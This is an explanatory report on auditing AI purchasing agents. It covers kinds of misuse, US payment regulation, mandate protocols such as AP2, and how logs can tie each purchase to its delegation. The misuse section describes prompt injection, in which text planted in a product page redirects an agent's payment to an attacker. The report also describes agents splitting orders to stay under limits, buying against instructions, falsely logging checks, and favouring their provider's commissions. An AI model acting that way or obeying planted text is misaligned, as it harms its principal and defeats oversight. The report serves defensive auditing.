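# Detecting Misuse of Delegated Purchasing Authority by AI Agents from Audit Logs

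## What counts as misuse when an AI agent is allowed to buy?

An AI purchasing agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that selects and pays for goods or services on behalf of a person or an organisation. Some agents only search and leave the final decision to the customer. Others complete the purchase after a single instruction, with no further human check. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports survey research in which half of Americans said they had made a retail purchase with the help of AI, but only 24% of consumers were willing to let an agent both shop and pay.

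When an AI agent is allowed to buy, a person no longer looks at the price and the seller before the purchase. An auditor who wants to know whether the agent stayed within its permission has to work from the audit log, the time-ordered record of actions kept by one or more of the systems involved. Most of the direct evidence on how well this works dates from 2026, and nearly all of it comes from simulated purchases or synthetic data.

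Suppose the manager of a research laboratory lets a purchasing agent buy consumables, such as gloves, pipette tips and reagents, without asking, up to $500 an order and $5,000 a month, until the end of the year. The laboratory is the principal, the party on whose behalf the agent buys. The permission is a delegation, with a scope (consumables), limits (the two amounts) and a duration. The supplier who receives the money is the counterparty. Some payment systems turn a delegation into a mandate, a signed and machine-readable record of what the principal authorised, but the delegation may also be just a sentence the manager typed into a settings page.

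Misuse here means any use of the delegated authority outside its terms or against its evident purpose, whatever the cause. An auditor therefore does not have to decide whether the agent intended to do wrong.

### Five ways the laboratory can lose money

The agent may make a mistake or exceed the terms of its delegation while pursuing its task. Suppose a researcher asks it to keep a long experiment supplied. The experiment needs $900 of enzyme, and the agent places two orders of $450 a few minutes apart. This is structuring, the splitting of a purchase so that each part stays under a limit, and it may result simply from a planning step that treats $500 as a maximum order size. Simpler errors also count, and they can lose money without any attack. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) presents a set of synthetic purchases for testing fraud detectors, with parameters from a working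 payment service. In this synthetic traffic, 20.3% of payments fail, agents retry 70% of the failures, and 65% of the retries pay a second time because they do not reuse the identifier that would mark them as repeats.

Someone may steer an agent by planting text in what it reads, an attack known as prompt injection. Suppose an agent opens a product page to buy $310 of gloves, and a sentence in the description tells purchasing software to send payment to a different account "for compliance". The agent then sends the money there. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports a researchers' test in which a planted notice in a service description redirected an agent's payment to an attacker's wallet, with valid signatures and a normal-looking audit trail.

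An insider may use the agent to hide their own misconduct. For example, a technician could ask it to buy $450 of storage boxes that nobody needs from a company he owns. The agent follows the instruction because he is a member of staff, and the log records the agent as the buyer.

An outsider may impersonate the agent. For example, someone with a stolen credential might order $495 of reagents in the agent's name for delivery to another address. The agent may have been idle at the time.

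Finally, a genuine seller may overcharge. The laboratory's usual supplier lists a case of pipette tips at $200, charges $260 and delivers the tips. The supplier's website, bank details and goods are all real.

The enzyme order is misuse by the agent in the ordinary sense. The redirected glove payment is also misuse by the agent, because the agent held real authority and used it against the laboratory's purpose, although the blame lies with whoever planted the text. In the case of the storage boxes, the technician misuses the authority through the agent. The impersonator's order is not misuse by the agent, because the agent bought nothing. The overcharge is not misuse by the agent either, unless the manager had told it to compare the charge with the listed price. In that case, the supplier overcharged and the agent also failed to make the check.

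An auditor still has to tell these cases apart because their remedies have little in common. Each of the six payments is under $500, and a bare payment record would look much the same for all of them, showing the agent's identifier, a supplier and an amount. The split order calls for changing the agent's instructions or the way the system counts orders. The planted text calls for blocking the page and warning other buyers. The storage boxes call for investigating a member of staff, the stolen credential for revoking it immediately and making a claim against the bank, and the pipette tips for requesting a refund. An auditor who files all of them under "agent misbehaved" will retrain or replace software that, in three of the five cases, did nothing its principal had forbidden.

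Identity checks help less here than they do with stolen cards. Payment specialists call it first-party fraud when the authorised party causes the loss, which checking the payer's identity cannot reveal. Srivastava and Paul argue that agent payments inherently fall into this category, because the party using the credential is the party that received it. This is true of the enzyme, the redirected gloves, the boxes and the pipette tips. Only the impersonator presents a false identity on the buyer's side. On the seller's side, six of the twenty types of fraud in Srivastava and Paul's benchmark involve a counterparty that is who it claims to be.

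Their own classification sorts losses by who caused them: the counterparty, the principal, an outsider or, where the loss is an error, nobody. They prefer this to a list of attack methods because such a list would never be complete (a poisoned tool description, a manipulated memory, a hostile merchant), whereas the money moves once, through one payment system. That is a sound reason for placing the detector at the payment. The classification is less useful to an auditor afterwards, because "outsider" covers both the person who wrote the planted text and the thief with the credential, and the laboratory has to respond to them quite differently. The five-way division keeps them separate, but it requires evidence that a payment record may not contain.

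### Broken limits, missed purposes and regret

Three orders of gloves show different ways a purchase can go wrong. In the first, the agent buys $620 of gloves in a single order, which exceeds a written limit. Anyone can detect this by comparing the amount with the limit.

In the second, the agent buys $480 of gloves while the storeroom holds two years' supply. Gloves are consumables and $480 is under $500, so the order satisfies every written term, but the manager plainly did not set up the delegation to buy unneeded stock. In Help Net Security's *As AI agents start making purchases, security teams must rethink risk*, Donald Kossmann, chief technology officer of the payments company Chargebacks911, calls this "intent drift", in which the agent operates within its permissions but produces an outcome that the user does not accept. Kossmann speaks for a vendor and offers no figures, but the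 problem he describes is real, and lawyers have raised it too. A legal alert on Mondaq gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight exactly to the traveller's specifications, with one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The traveller never said that the connection had to be usable, but most people would take that for granted.

In the third order, the agent buys $180 of gloves that the laboratory needs, but a researcher finds them stiff and wishes the agent had chosen another brand. This is regret, and it becomes misuse only if somebody had told the agent about the preferred brand or the agent could have learned of it from the laboratory's earlier orders.

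The second order is hard to distinguish from the third. One workable test is to ask what a sensible reader of the delegation, knowing what the agent could have known, would have said about the purchase at the time. If the agent had access to the stock list, the purpose was evident and the $480 order went against it. The case for misuse is much weaker if the list was a sheet of paper on the storeroom door. Regret, by contrast, depends on a preference that nobody had expressed or on something that happened later. The test will not settle every case, since no principal can write down every contingency, and a principal who regrets a purchase has a reason to remember the instructions differently or deny having given them.

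### When the law calls the payment authorised

In the United States, counting as misuse only what a bank treats as unauthorised would miss most of the cases above. The law determines whether the customer or the bank bears a loss, and it often assigns the loss to the customer even where the agent went beyond its instructions.

Regulation E governs electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised only if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the means of access. A consumer who gives someone a debit card and permission to make transfers is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the permission, until the consumer tells the bank that the permission has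 ended. The regulation covers accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so it would protect a researcher's own account but not the laboratory's.

Regulation Z, which governs credit cards, reaches further. CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* count organisations among cardholders and define unauthorised use as use without actual, implied or apparent authority and without benefit to the cardholder. The interpretation again makes the cardholder liable for someone who received the card and exceeded the authority given, until the cardholder notifies the issuer. For the $620 of gloves the difference is large. If the use were unauthorised, the laboratory's liability would normally stop at $50. As it is, the laboratory gave the agent the card and received the gloves, and it would probably owe the full amount. (An organisation with ten or more employee cards from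 one issuer may have agreed to other terms altogether.)

Bank transfers by businesses fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that every state has adopted in nearly the same form. West Virginia's version, *§46-4A-202. Authorized and verified payment orders*, lets a bank and its customer agree on a security procedure for verifying payment orders. An order that passes the procedure binds the customer "whether or not authorized" if the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank proves that it acted in good faith and followed both the procedure and any written instruction from the customer restricting which orders to accept. A $500 limit might therefore protect the laboratory if the bank has it as a written instruction, but not if it exists only in the agent's settings.

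None of these texts was written with software in mind. Both regulations refer to a "person" who exceeds authority, with family members and co-workers as examples, and Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation. The alert on Mondaq nevertheless treats responsibility between user and bank as largely settled. In its view, whoever gives credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for what follows, unless the bank had notice of a revocation or breached its own security procedure. Prompt injection looks less settled. Under the interpretation of Regulation Z, a transaction that someone initiates through fraud is unauthorised even if they never obtained the card, and an attacker who plants an instruction arguably initiates a transaction in this way. The corresponding comment on Regulation E mentions only a person who obtained the means of access by fraud or robbery,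 and the attacker in the glove example never had the means of access.

The statutes do not settle disputes between the user and the company that provides the agent. According to the Mondaq alert, common-law principles apply to these disputes case by case, and the outcome depends on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. The alert also warns merchants that customers who dislike the agent's choice may claim a failure of delivery, because Regulation Z lets consumers dispute goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. Legal labels can therefore mislead an auditor, since misuse can occur in a payment that the bank calls authorised, and customers may dispute proper purchases.

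### The banks' warning of September 2026

Banks are concerned about the same gap. On 22 September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published a joint paper, *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*. According to Reuters' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn* (2026), they warned that the technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections. They pointed to agents that type customers' card details directly into websites and agents that steer users towards payment methods with weaker protection. The paper also says, as quoted by PYMNTS, that it is unclear how liability is divided and that dispute processes leave out some of the parties involved.

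The banks propose five principles: transparency, safety, privacy and data, choice, and interoperability. InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026) describes them as voluntary and non-binding, with no timetable for adoption, and The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles* adds that a paper on putting them into practice is to follow. InfoCom's account also includes the worry that higher commissions, or lower computing costs for the agent's provider, might influence which products the agent puts first. An agent that buys the laboratory's reagents from whichever supplier pays its provider the most could work against its principal even if every purchase stays under $500.

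The banks' most useful proposal for an auditor is that each transaction carry an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer granted and what happened before and after payment (PYMNTS, *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome*, 2026). Three weeks earlier, EMVCo (2026), the technical body behind the specifications for chip cards, had released a draft framework that addresses the same problem of showing that a consumer delegated authority to an agent. Unclear liability costs the banks money, which gives them an interest in the matter, and the reports by Reuters and PYMNTS contain no count of losses, so the paper is better evidence of what the banks expect than of how often agents misspend.

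### Measuring a detector

How often agents misuse their purchasing authority matters a great deal for any system that tries to detect it. As an invented example, suppose a group of laboratories with the same arrangement places 10,000 orders in a year, 100 of which are misuse. A detector scans the log and flags orders for review.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 80 | 20 | 100 |
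| Proper purchases | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all orders that are misuse, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of misuse that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of proper purchases that it flags, here 495 of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are misuse, here 80 of 575, or about 14%, so about six of every seven flags are false alarms despite the high recall and low false-positive rate.

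Precision depends on how common misuse is as well as on the detector. With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, precision equals *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). If misuse made up 10% of orders, the same detector would have a precision of 64%. At 0.1%, precision would fall below 2%, and a reviewer would have to check about sixty flags to find one real case.

Recall alone is a poor measure of a detector, because a vendor can truthfully advertise a higher figure by flagging more activity. Srivastava and Paul show this on their synthetic traffic by refitting one detector to different review budgets, where a budget is the share of proper activity that the operator is willing to have flagged. The detector caught 26% of the attacks at a 1% budget, 44% at both 5% and 10%, and 69% at 20%.

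The counts also depend on decisions that come before any detector runs. Someone has to decide whether to judge orders singly or together, since neither of the two $450 enzyme orders is misuse on its own but the pair is. They also have to decide whether the overcharged pipette tips belong in the top row of the table. Srivastava and Paul count overcharging as an attack and put accidental double payments in a separate category, so their recall measures detection of fraud in general, which includes some cases that aren't misuse by the agent and leaves out some that are. Finally, someone has to fill in the cell for misuse that the detector missed. Experimenters using synthetic data know that number because they planted the cases themselves, but a real laboratory knows only about the misuse that somebody has found.

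## What do the records of an agent's purchase contain?

The laboratory's purchase of overpriced pipette tips leaves records in at least five places. A researcher asks the agent for a case of tips. The agent opens the supplier's product page, which lists the case at $200, fills a basket, accepts a total of $260 and sends the payment. A payment company moves the money and the supplier ships the tips, all under the permission the manager set up earlier. The table lists the fields an auditor would want from each system, although a real system may keep only some of them.

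| Record | Usual holder | Useful fields | Content for the tips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trace | The laboratory or the agent's provider | The request, each text the agent read and its source, stated reasoning, tool calls, results | The researcher's message, the page listing $200, the step that accepted $260 |
| Payment request | The agent's wallet or payment service | Agent identifier, payee, amount, quoted price, retry identifier, request identifier, time | $260 to the supplier |
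| Settlement receipt | The payment company or network | Success or failure, payment identifier, network confirmation, time | One successful payment of $260 |
| Seller's order | The supplier | Order number, items, quantities, prices, total, buyer, delivery address | One case at $260 |
| Principal's authorisation | The laboratory or the issuer of a mandate | Who granted it, to which agent, scope, limits, start and end | Consumables, $500 an order, $5,000 a month, until the end of the year |

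Four of these records can be accurate without revealing the overcharge. The payment request, the receipt and the order all show $260, and the authorisation allows anything up to $500. The $200 price remains only in the trace (the record of one agent run) or in an old copy of the supplier's catalogue. If the agent's provider deletes the trace, the laboratory has little to support its request for a refund.

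Srivastava and Paul single out three fields in their synthetic records. The first is a request fingerprint, a separate identifier for each intended purchase. Without it, an accidental double payment for one case of tips looks the same as two intended purchases of one case each. The second is the price the seller quoted, which has to be present on honest payments too, or its presence alone would reveal the fraud. The third is the source of each text that reached the agent: the user, a tool, a knowledge base or the agent's memory. "Send payment to the new account" is a legitimate instruction if the manager wrote it and an attack if it came from a product page.

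Real payment logs are less complete. Srivastava and Paul took their parameters from a working payment service where every settlement carried an agent identifier, but only 0.47% carried a session identifier, which would group the payments from one run. Only six agents made those payments, and one of them made 81.6%, so other services may well keep better or worse records. An auditor there would have to use timing to infer which payments belong to the same run, for example by assuming that a new run starts after thirty minutes without activity. That rule worked perfectly on the synthetic purchases, but the generator had left clear gaps between runs, and a laboratory agent that works all day might not.

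### Five levels of observation

Srivastava and Paul sort the evidence into five observation levels by where it could be collected. The agent level covers the software's inputs and reasoning. The wire level covers the payment request as the agent sends it, and the rail level covers the system that settles the payment. The counterparty level covers the seller and its prices, and the principal level covers the authority behind the purchase. At each level, they separate evidence found in a single request from evidence that requires accumulated history.

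| Level | Evidence in one request | Evidence from history |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Planted instructions, stated intention, source of each text | Drifting reasoning, repeated plans to evade a limit, changes of configuration |
| Wire | Amount, payee, service address, retry identifier, category | Frequency, gradual increases, structuring, the agent's usual spending |
| Rail | Whether the payment settled, transaction identifier, network | Failure rates, delays before settlement is final |
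| Counterparty | Whether price, address and payee match what the buyer now expects | Price drift, reliability, age, reputation |
| Principal | Whether this principal authorised this agent for this action | Spending across the organisation, budget used, activity of related agents |

The two $450 enzyme orders show why it matters whether a check uses a single request or the agent's payment history, because only the history links the two orders. A check on a single request needs no stored data, can run before the money moves, and can refuse a payment if a necessary field is missing. A check on history needs a database, and it cannot refuse every agent without a history, because no new customer has one. A seller can also corrupt the history by raising its prices a little each month, so that $260 eventually looks normal.

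No single party observes all five levels, which is one reason conventional payment systems use several fraud vendors side by side. Even together, the five levels don't cover the stock in a laboratory's storeroom, so the $480 of unneeded gloves would look proper unless the auditor also had the inventory.

Srivastava and Paul judge a detector only on the attacks that its level can observe, which they call the level's jurisdiction. Where an attack begins does not determine which levels can observe it. A planted instruction begins at the agent level and leaves a sign at the wire level only if the agent acts on it. If somebody swaps the payee's address after the agent has decided, its reasoning contains no sign of the swap. A detector that reads only the reasoning will miss every such swap, and Srivastava and Paul record its result as "not applicable" instead of zero.

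Leaving cells blank is fair when scoring the detector, but the laboratory still loses the money, so anyone buying a detector should ask about the blank cells as well as the scores. Some cases also require records from two levels. If the agent states in its reasoning that it will pay $200 but then submits a request to pay $260, an auditor needs both records to find the contradiction.

In one of the benchmark's twenty types of fraud, a seller takes the full price and delivers a cheaper grade of service. This fraud is invisible at all five levels. Srivastava and Paul keep it as a control, because a detector that appeared to catch it would be reacting to something else. The same fraud is more likely to be caught with physical goods, since somebody in the laboratory can open the box and read the label.

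### What the Agent Payments Protocol signs and stores

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) turns an agent's permission to buy into mandates that other companies can check. The supplier and the bank never see a permission that exists only in the agent's settings. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines a checkout mandate for what the agent buys and a payment mandate for the money. Each has an open form, which sets limits, and a closed form, which covers one particular purchase.

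When nobody is present to approve the order, the laboratory's purchase would run as follows:

1. The agent drafts open mandates from the manager's instructions. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code and not on a language model, shows them to the manager for approval. The open mandates include the agent's public key, so that only a holder of the matching private key can use them.
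2. The agent fills a basket, and the supplier returns a signed description of the checkout.
3. The agent puts a hash of that description into both closed mandates and signs them. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if anyone alters the text.
4. The supplier compares the closed checkout mandate with the limits in the open one. The company that provides the payment credential does the same for the payment mandate, as does the card network if one is involved.
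5. The supplier and its payment processor return receipts that refer to the mandates by their hashes. A successful checkout receipt includes an order number, and a payment receipt includes a payment identifier. Failed attempts produce receipts with an error code.

Under AP2, either the manager or an agent provider on a trusted list can sign an open mandate. The worked examples in the specification use a key labelled as an agent provider's. An auditor who finds a provider's signature is relying on the provider's assurance that the manager approved the limits.

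Most of the laboratory's terms would fit into AP2's *Payment Mandate*, which can set a maximum for each payment, a total budget, a list of permitted payees and a range of dates. The budget doesn't reset each month, so the manager would need a new mandate every month to enforce the $5,000 limit. The payment limit is defined as a whole number of cents, so $500 is written as 50000, but the example beside the definition uses 100.50. A developer who copied the example's format could write a limit that another company reads as a hundredth of the intended amount.

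The scope is harder to express. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* limits purchases by listing acceptable item identifiers and required quantities, and it has no built-in categories such as "consumables". An open checkout mandate also cannot cover several checkouts. Developers can define other kinds of limits, but for now AP2 suits an instruction like "buy these shoes when the price drops" better than a standing permission to keep a storeroom supplied.

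In a dispute, an auditor can recompute the hashes to confirm that the mandates and receipts belong together. The agent and the supplier may each be able to produce the checkout records. The agent, the credential provider, the network and the payment processor may be able to produce the payment records. AP2 does not specify how long any of them must keep these records or how an auditor can retrieve them. A company may not hold the whole permission, because the agent discloses only the limits relevant to the purchase.

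The mandates don't include the researcher's original words. AP2 leaves the agent to work out the task and draft the terms, so a mandate is evidence of what the manager approved on the screen. If the agent misread the request and the manager approved the draft without noticing, the signed record will show the mistaken terms as approved.

### Payment before delivery and payment after a quote

AP2 covers the authority to make a purchase and leaves moving the money to other systems. Its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample purchases by card and by x402, a protocol for paying online services over a blockchain, and these two payment methods leave quite different evidence.

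Under x402, a server responds to the agent's request with a price, a recipient address and the kind of asset it accepts. The agent pays, repeats the request with proof of payment, and then receives the service. A laboratory agent would more likely use this for a database query than for a case of pipette tips. The blockchain keeps a durable record of the payment but no evidence that the service arrived or was worth the price. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, lists this separation of payment from service among the main weaknesses of such systems, along with weak links between a payment and the intention behind it.

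The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) follows the familiar pattern of a basket, a checkout and an order. UCP's *Schema Reference* (2026) requires every checkout to have an identifier and a list of items, but makes information about the buyer optional. When a purchase also uses AP2, UCP requires the checkout mandate to contain the seller's full signed checkout. The buying side's signature therefore also covers the seller's, and neither side can later substitute a different quote.

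Every x402 seller demands payment before delivery, so an auditor cannot treat that demand as an indicator. In a checkout protocol, the buyer authorises an amount before the seller takes it, so a seller who insists on taking the money early stands out. Srivastava and Paul expect that an auditor could find some overcharges in checkout records that could not be found in x402 records, by comparing the quote with the order and the amount authorised with the amount taken. They have no agent purchases made through a checkout protocol on which to test this.

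The pipette tips example suggests where signed records would fall short. If the supplier signs a checkout for $200 and then charges $260, the signed records conflict and the laboratory has a strong case. But if the product page lists $200 and the signed checkout already lists $260, the signatures confirm only that the agent accepted the higher price, and the auditor still needs the trace.

Card networks keep their own payment records. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives agents tokenised credentials, which stand in for the card number and limit what the agent may do. According to Zhang and colleagues, the card system processes each agent purchase as an independent authorisation. The two enzyme orders would appear as two approved payments, and someone would still have to connect them. When the seller or its processor sends a transaction to the card issuer, AP2 allows it to add a signal that an agent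 was involved, but does not require this. Without the signal, the issuer's record of the tips could look like any other online purchase.

Common formats are still under development. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that writes authentication standards, announced in April that it would develop specifications for agent payments, starting from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes mandates as a durable record of consent. They are durable in that nobody can alter them unnoticed, but AP2 sets no retention period, so any duty to keep them has to come from a card network's rules, a contract or the law.

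### Naming both the user and the agent

Even a complete payment record can name the wrong actor. Online services usually decide what to allow by checking an access token, which is data that an application presents as evidence of permission. Many tokens consist of signed statements called claims, one of which identifies the user. Another, the "act" (actor) claim, can show that the user delegated the task and identify who is carrying it out (South, 2025, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*). For the pipette tips, the token would name the researcher as the user and the purchasing agent as the actor. If that agent handed the job to a second agent, the token could name the second as the current actor and record the first in a nested "act" claim.

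Many logs show only the user. The agent often works with the user's own token or in a browser where the user has already logged in, so the service records the agent's order exactly as if the user had placed it. South points out that agents operating a website through its visual interface bypass the controls that depend on tokens. A gateway may also exchange a detailed token for the simple key that an older service expects, and that service can then log only the key's owner.

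When several people share an agent, the user named in the token may not be the person who made the request. Suppose the laboratory's agent runs under the manager's account. If the technician orders storage boxes from his own company, the token names the manager and the agent, and the technician appears only in the trace. South, writing in October 2025, found no popular protocol that supported agents working for several people with different permissions. For a laboratory worried about insiders, recording who made each request may matter more than recording which agent carried it out.

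An "act" claim also does not identify the task. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a person who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway, using a permission the person may have approved weeks earlier. The retailer, the payment service and the agent's provider all hold accurate records, but only the provider's record contains the instruction not to buy. Luitel proposes a random task reference that would be included in every request and recorded in each company's log. Without something similar, an auditor may be unable to tell which delegation a purchase belongs to.

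### Detecting changes to a log

A log is weak evidence if the company that keeps it can quietly edit it. One defence is a hash chain, in which the system computes a hash of each new entry together with the previous hash. For entry *e*ₙ, the hash is *h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ), where *H* is the hash function. Suppose entry 57 records the $260 payment and an administrator later changes the amount to $200. The stored hash for entry 57 no longer matches the entry. If the administrator recomputes that hash, the stored hash for entry 58 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. Deleting an entry from the middle also breaks the chain.

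The administrator could recompute all the hashes, so the chain protects the log only if someone outside the administrator's control holds a recent hash. The system could, for example, send one to the laboratory's auditor every night. The administrator could still change entries made since the last hash was sent, or delete them from the end of the log without leaving a gap. A digital signature on a record shows which key signed it and that the content has not changed since, but an administrator who controls the key can alter the record and sign the new version.

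Neither method can show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If the agent logs "price checked" without checking the price, the chain will preserve a false entry. If the agent buys something through a browser that the logging system does not cover, the chain will still be intact because the purchase was never logged. An auditor can find some omissions by comparing records from parties with different interests. If a supplier has a record of an order that is missing from the laboratory's log, one of the two records is wrong. The comparison fails when every party receives the same false information. In the redirected payment described earlier, the agent had accepted the attacker's instruction, so the signatures were valid.

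*ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) gives a worked example of the same limit. A company approves four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units, plus one alternative recipient for each, and allows at most one change of recipient. It then decides to redirect the 12-unit payment to its alternative recipient. A compromised agent sends the 12 units to the old recipient and redirects one of the 4-unit payments instead. Sixteen of the 24 units go to the wrong recipients, although every transfer has a valid signature and only one recipient has changed. The result assumes that the payments fall due before the payment service can verify the company's latest decision. AP2 has safeguards against overlapping mandates, so the example may not apply to it. But the example does show that a signature only proves a payment was among those the company approved, and the company may have changed its mind since.

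### What the AI AGENT Act would require

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, would make some of this record-keeping compulsory. Records are a small part of the bill, whose stated purpose is to promote competition and reduce the cost to consumers of switching between online services. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that large platforms would have to let users delegate their access to AI agents. Providers of those agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission and certify that they meet duties on data use, privacy and cybersecurity that users cannot waive.

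The bill calls such software a "custodial user agent", meaning one that a user has authorised in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way. According to Luitel, the bill would generally require these agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority and for keeping auditable records of the agent's actions.

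How much this would help with the pipette tip purchase depends on what counts as an action. A record of the page listing $200 would supply the missing evidence, but a record of the $260 payment would add little to what the bank already has. Luitel also notes that the bill would not expressly require a verifiable chain linking the user's instruction to the records of the retailer and the payment service. The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), a guide to a discussion draft from June, describes a framework for individuals to designate these agents. If the introduced bill takes the same approach, it might not cover an organisation's purchasing agent, such as the laboratory's.

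The officially published text of S. 5051 is the version introduced in the Senate, and a bill at that stage imposes no duties. NIST has already begun related work. Its February 2026 draft concept paper proposes starting with agents that operate within an organisation, on systems the organisation controls, and addressing agents from untrusted outside sources later. The laboratory's agent falls into the second group from the pipette tip supplier's point of view.

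## Can each purchase be tied to the permission behind it?

Even a complete, unaltered record of every payment may not show which permission the agent used for each one. This matters little if the agent holds only one delegation, but if it holds more than one, whether a payment was misuse can depend on which delegation the agent used.

Suppose the laboratory's manager replaces the agent's single delegation with two, one for a cell-culture project and one for a sequencing project. Each lets the agent spend up to $600 on consumables. The agent then makes six charges of $200, $150, $250, $100, $180 and $220 through the same account. The log fits both of these divisions:

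| Cell culture | Sequencing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $200 + $150 + $250 = $600 | $100 + $180 + $220 = $500 | Both caps hold |
| $200 + $250 + $180 = $630 | $150 + $100 + $220 = $470 | Cell culture is $30 over |

Each of the six charges could belong to either project, which gives 2⁶ = 64 possible assignments. Both caps hold in 12 of them, and the agent exceeds one cap in the other 52. The agent didn't assign its purchases at random, so these counts can't be used as the odds that it stayed within both caps.

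### The proof

Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that this problem affects any log that leaves out the delegation. Let *D* be the set of delegations, *E* the recorded events, *C* the recorded links between causes and effects, and *A* the attributes of each event, such as the actor, action and time. A relation *R* ⊆ *D* × *E* pairs each event with the delegation it ran under. If the attributes do not encode this pairing, two different relations *R* and *R′* can produce exactly the same log (*E*, *C*, *A*), so nobody can recover the true pairing from the log alone.

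The proof needs only two delegations, *d*₁ and *d*₂, and at least two events. Choose two different groups of events, *S* and *S′*, each containing some of the events but not all. Let *R* assign the events in *S* to *d*₁ and the rest to *d*₂, and let *R′* do the same with *S′*. The two relations differ because the groups differ. The logging system, written as a function *F*, keeps the events, links and attributes and discards the relation:

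*F*(*E*, *C*, *A*, *D*, *R*) = (*E*, *C*, *A*) = *F*(*E*, *C*, *A*, *D*, *R′*)

In the laboratory, *S* could be the charges of $200, $150 and $250, and *S′* the charges of $200, $250 and $180.

A log cannot show which permission a purchase relied on if it omits the permission and contains nothing that depends on it. Some real purchase records do identify the permission, such as a receipt that refers to a signed payment mandate by its hash. An "act" claim in an access token is less help, because it would name the same manager and the same agent for both projects.

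An auditor also can't reliably use the terms of the delegations to match purchases to permissions, because that assumes the agent used each permission within its scope, which is what the auditor is trying to find out. Suppose the cell-culture permission covered only reagents and the sequencing permission only plastics. If the auditor sorted the charges by product, a reagent bought with the sequencing money would be attributed to the cell-culture permission and look proper.

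Some conclusions don't depend on how the auditor assigns charges to permissions. If the six charges had totaled more than $1,200, the agent would have exceeded at least one cap under any assignment. The actual total of $1,100 isn't enough to show whether it exceeded one.

The gap can also help a dishonest customer. Where a payment can be reversed, Srivastava and Paul expect the easiest fraud to be a false claim that the agent acted without authority. Nobody can disprove that claim without a record of what the customer delegated.

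### Session numbers, time windows and trace identifiers

When identifiers are missing, auditors often group events that appear to belong together. Analysts who reconstruct business processes from computer records call this the correlation problem. *Event-Case Correlation for Process Mining using Probabilistic Optimization* (2022) describes software that uses knowledge of the process to group events when the order or claim number is missing. Such knowledge is most useful when the steps follow a regular order, but an AI agent may take different steps each time it receives the same instruction.

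Grouping purchases by session number can separate purchases made under the same delegation. Suppose a payment for the cell-culture project fails and the agent tries again in a new session. It also starts a sub-agent, a second agent that handles part of the task, and the sub-agent orders the enzyme in its own session. One delegation now has three session numbers, with nothing to connect them.

A time window groups events that happen within, say, thirty seconds of each other. If the agent restocks both projects on Monday morning, the window mixes their purchases. If one item is out of stock until Thursday, the window separates it from the rest of its project. A shorter window would mix fewer purchases but split more projects, and a longer one would do the reverse.

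Trace identifiers come from distributed tracing, a technique for following a request through several computer systems. Every step the request causes carries the same identifier, which groups the steps by cause. Mishra and Sharad's central point is that this grouping need not match a grouping by permission. A nightly stock check could cause orders for both projects, so that one identifier covers two delegations. Several orders placed in parallel for the same project could also each have their own identifier.

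The agent's own identifier is more reliable, and it is enough for detecting spending that is unusual for that agent. Srivastava and Paul ran their fraud detectors on synthetic purchases twice, once restarting the history with each session and once keeping one history per agent across sessions, and the results agreed to three decimal places. The agent's identifier is not enough for checking a cap, because it would combine the two projects into a single total of $1,100.

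### How a gateway would label each purchase

Mishra and Sharad conclude that a system has to record the delegation when the agent acts, because nobody can reliably infer it afterwards. They propose a gateway, a piece of software between the agent and the outside services it uses, which writes records in a common format. For the laboratory it would work as follows:

1. The manager approves the cell-culture permission. The gateway mints (creates) an identifier for it, say D1, and binds D1 to the manager's authenticated account and the time of issue. The sequencing permission becomes D2.
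2. When the agent places an order, the request passes through the gateway, which attaches the delegation identifier to its record. The gateway treats any other labels that the agent supplies as unverified hints.
3. If the agent passes part of the task to a sub-agent, the gateway passes on D1 or creates a child identifier that names D1 as its parent. The chain of parents and children is the delegation's lineage.
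4. The gateway translates each service's own commands into a few common verbs (read, write, share and invoke) so that an auditor can search all the services together.
5. If a request arrives without a delegation, the gateway marks the delegation as unknown. Otherwise an auditor could not distinguish a purchase made without any delegation from one whose record is incomplete.

To check the cell-culture cap, the auditor adds up every charge under D1 and its descendants. If a charge's label is unknown, the total becomes a range. For example, if the charges of $200, $150 and $250 carry the D1 label and the $100 charge's label is unknown, the project has spent either $600 or $700, and the auditor knows which charge to investigate.

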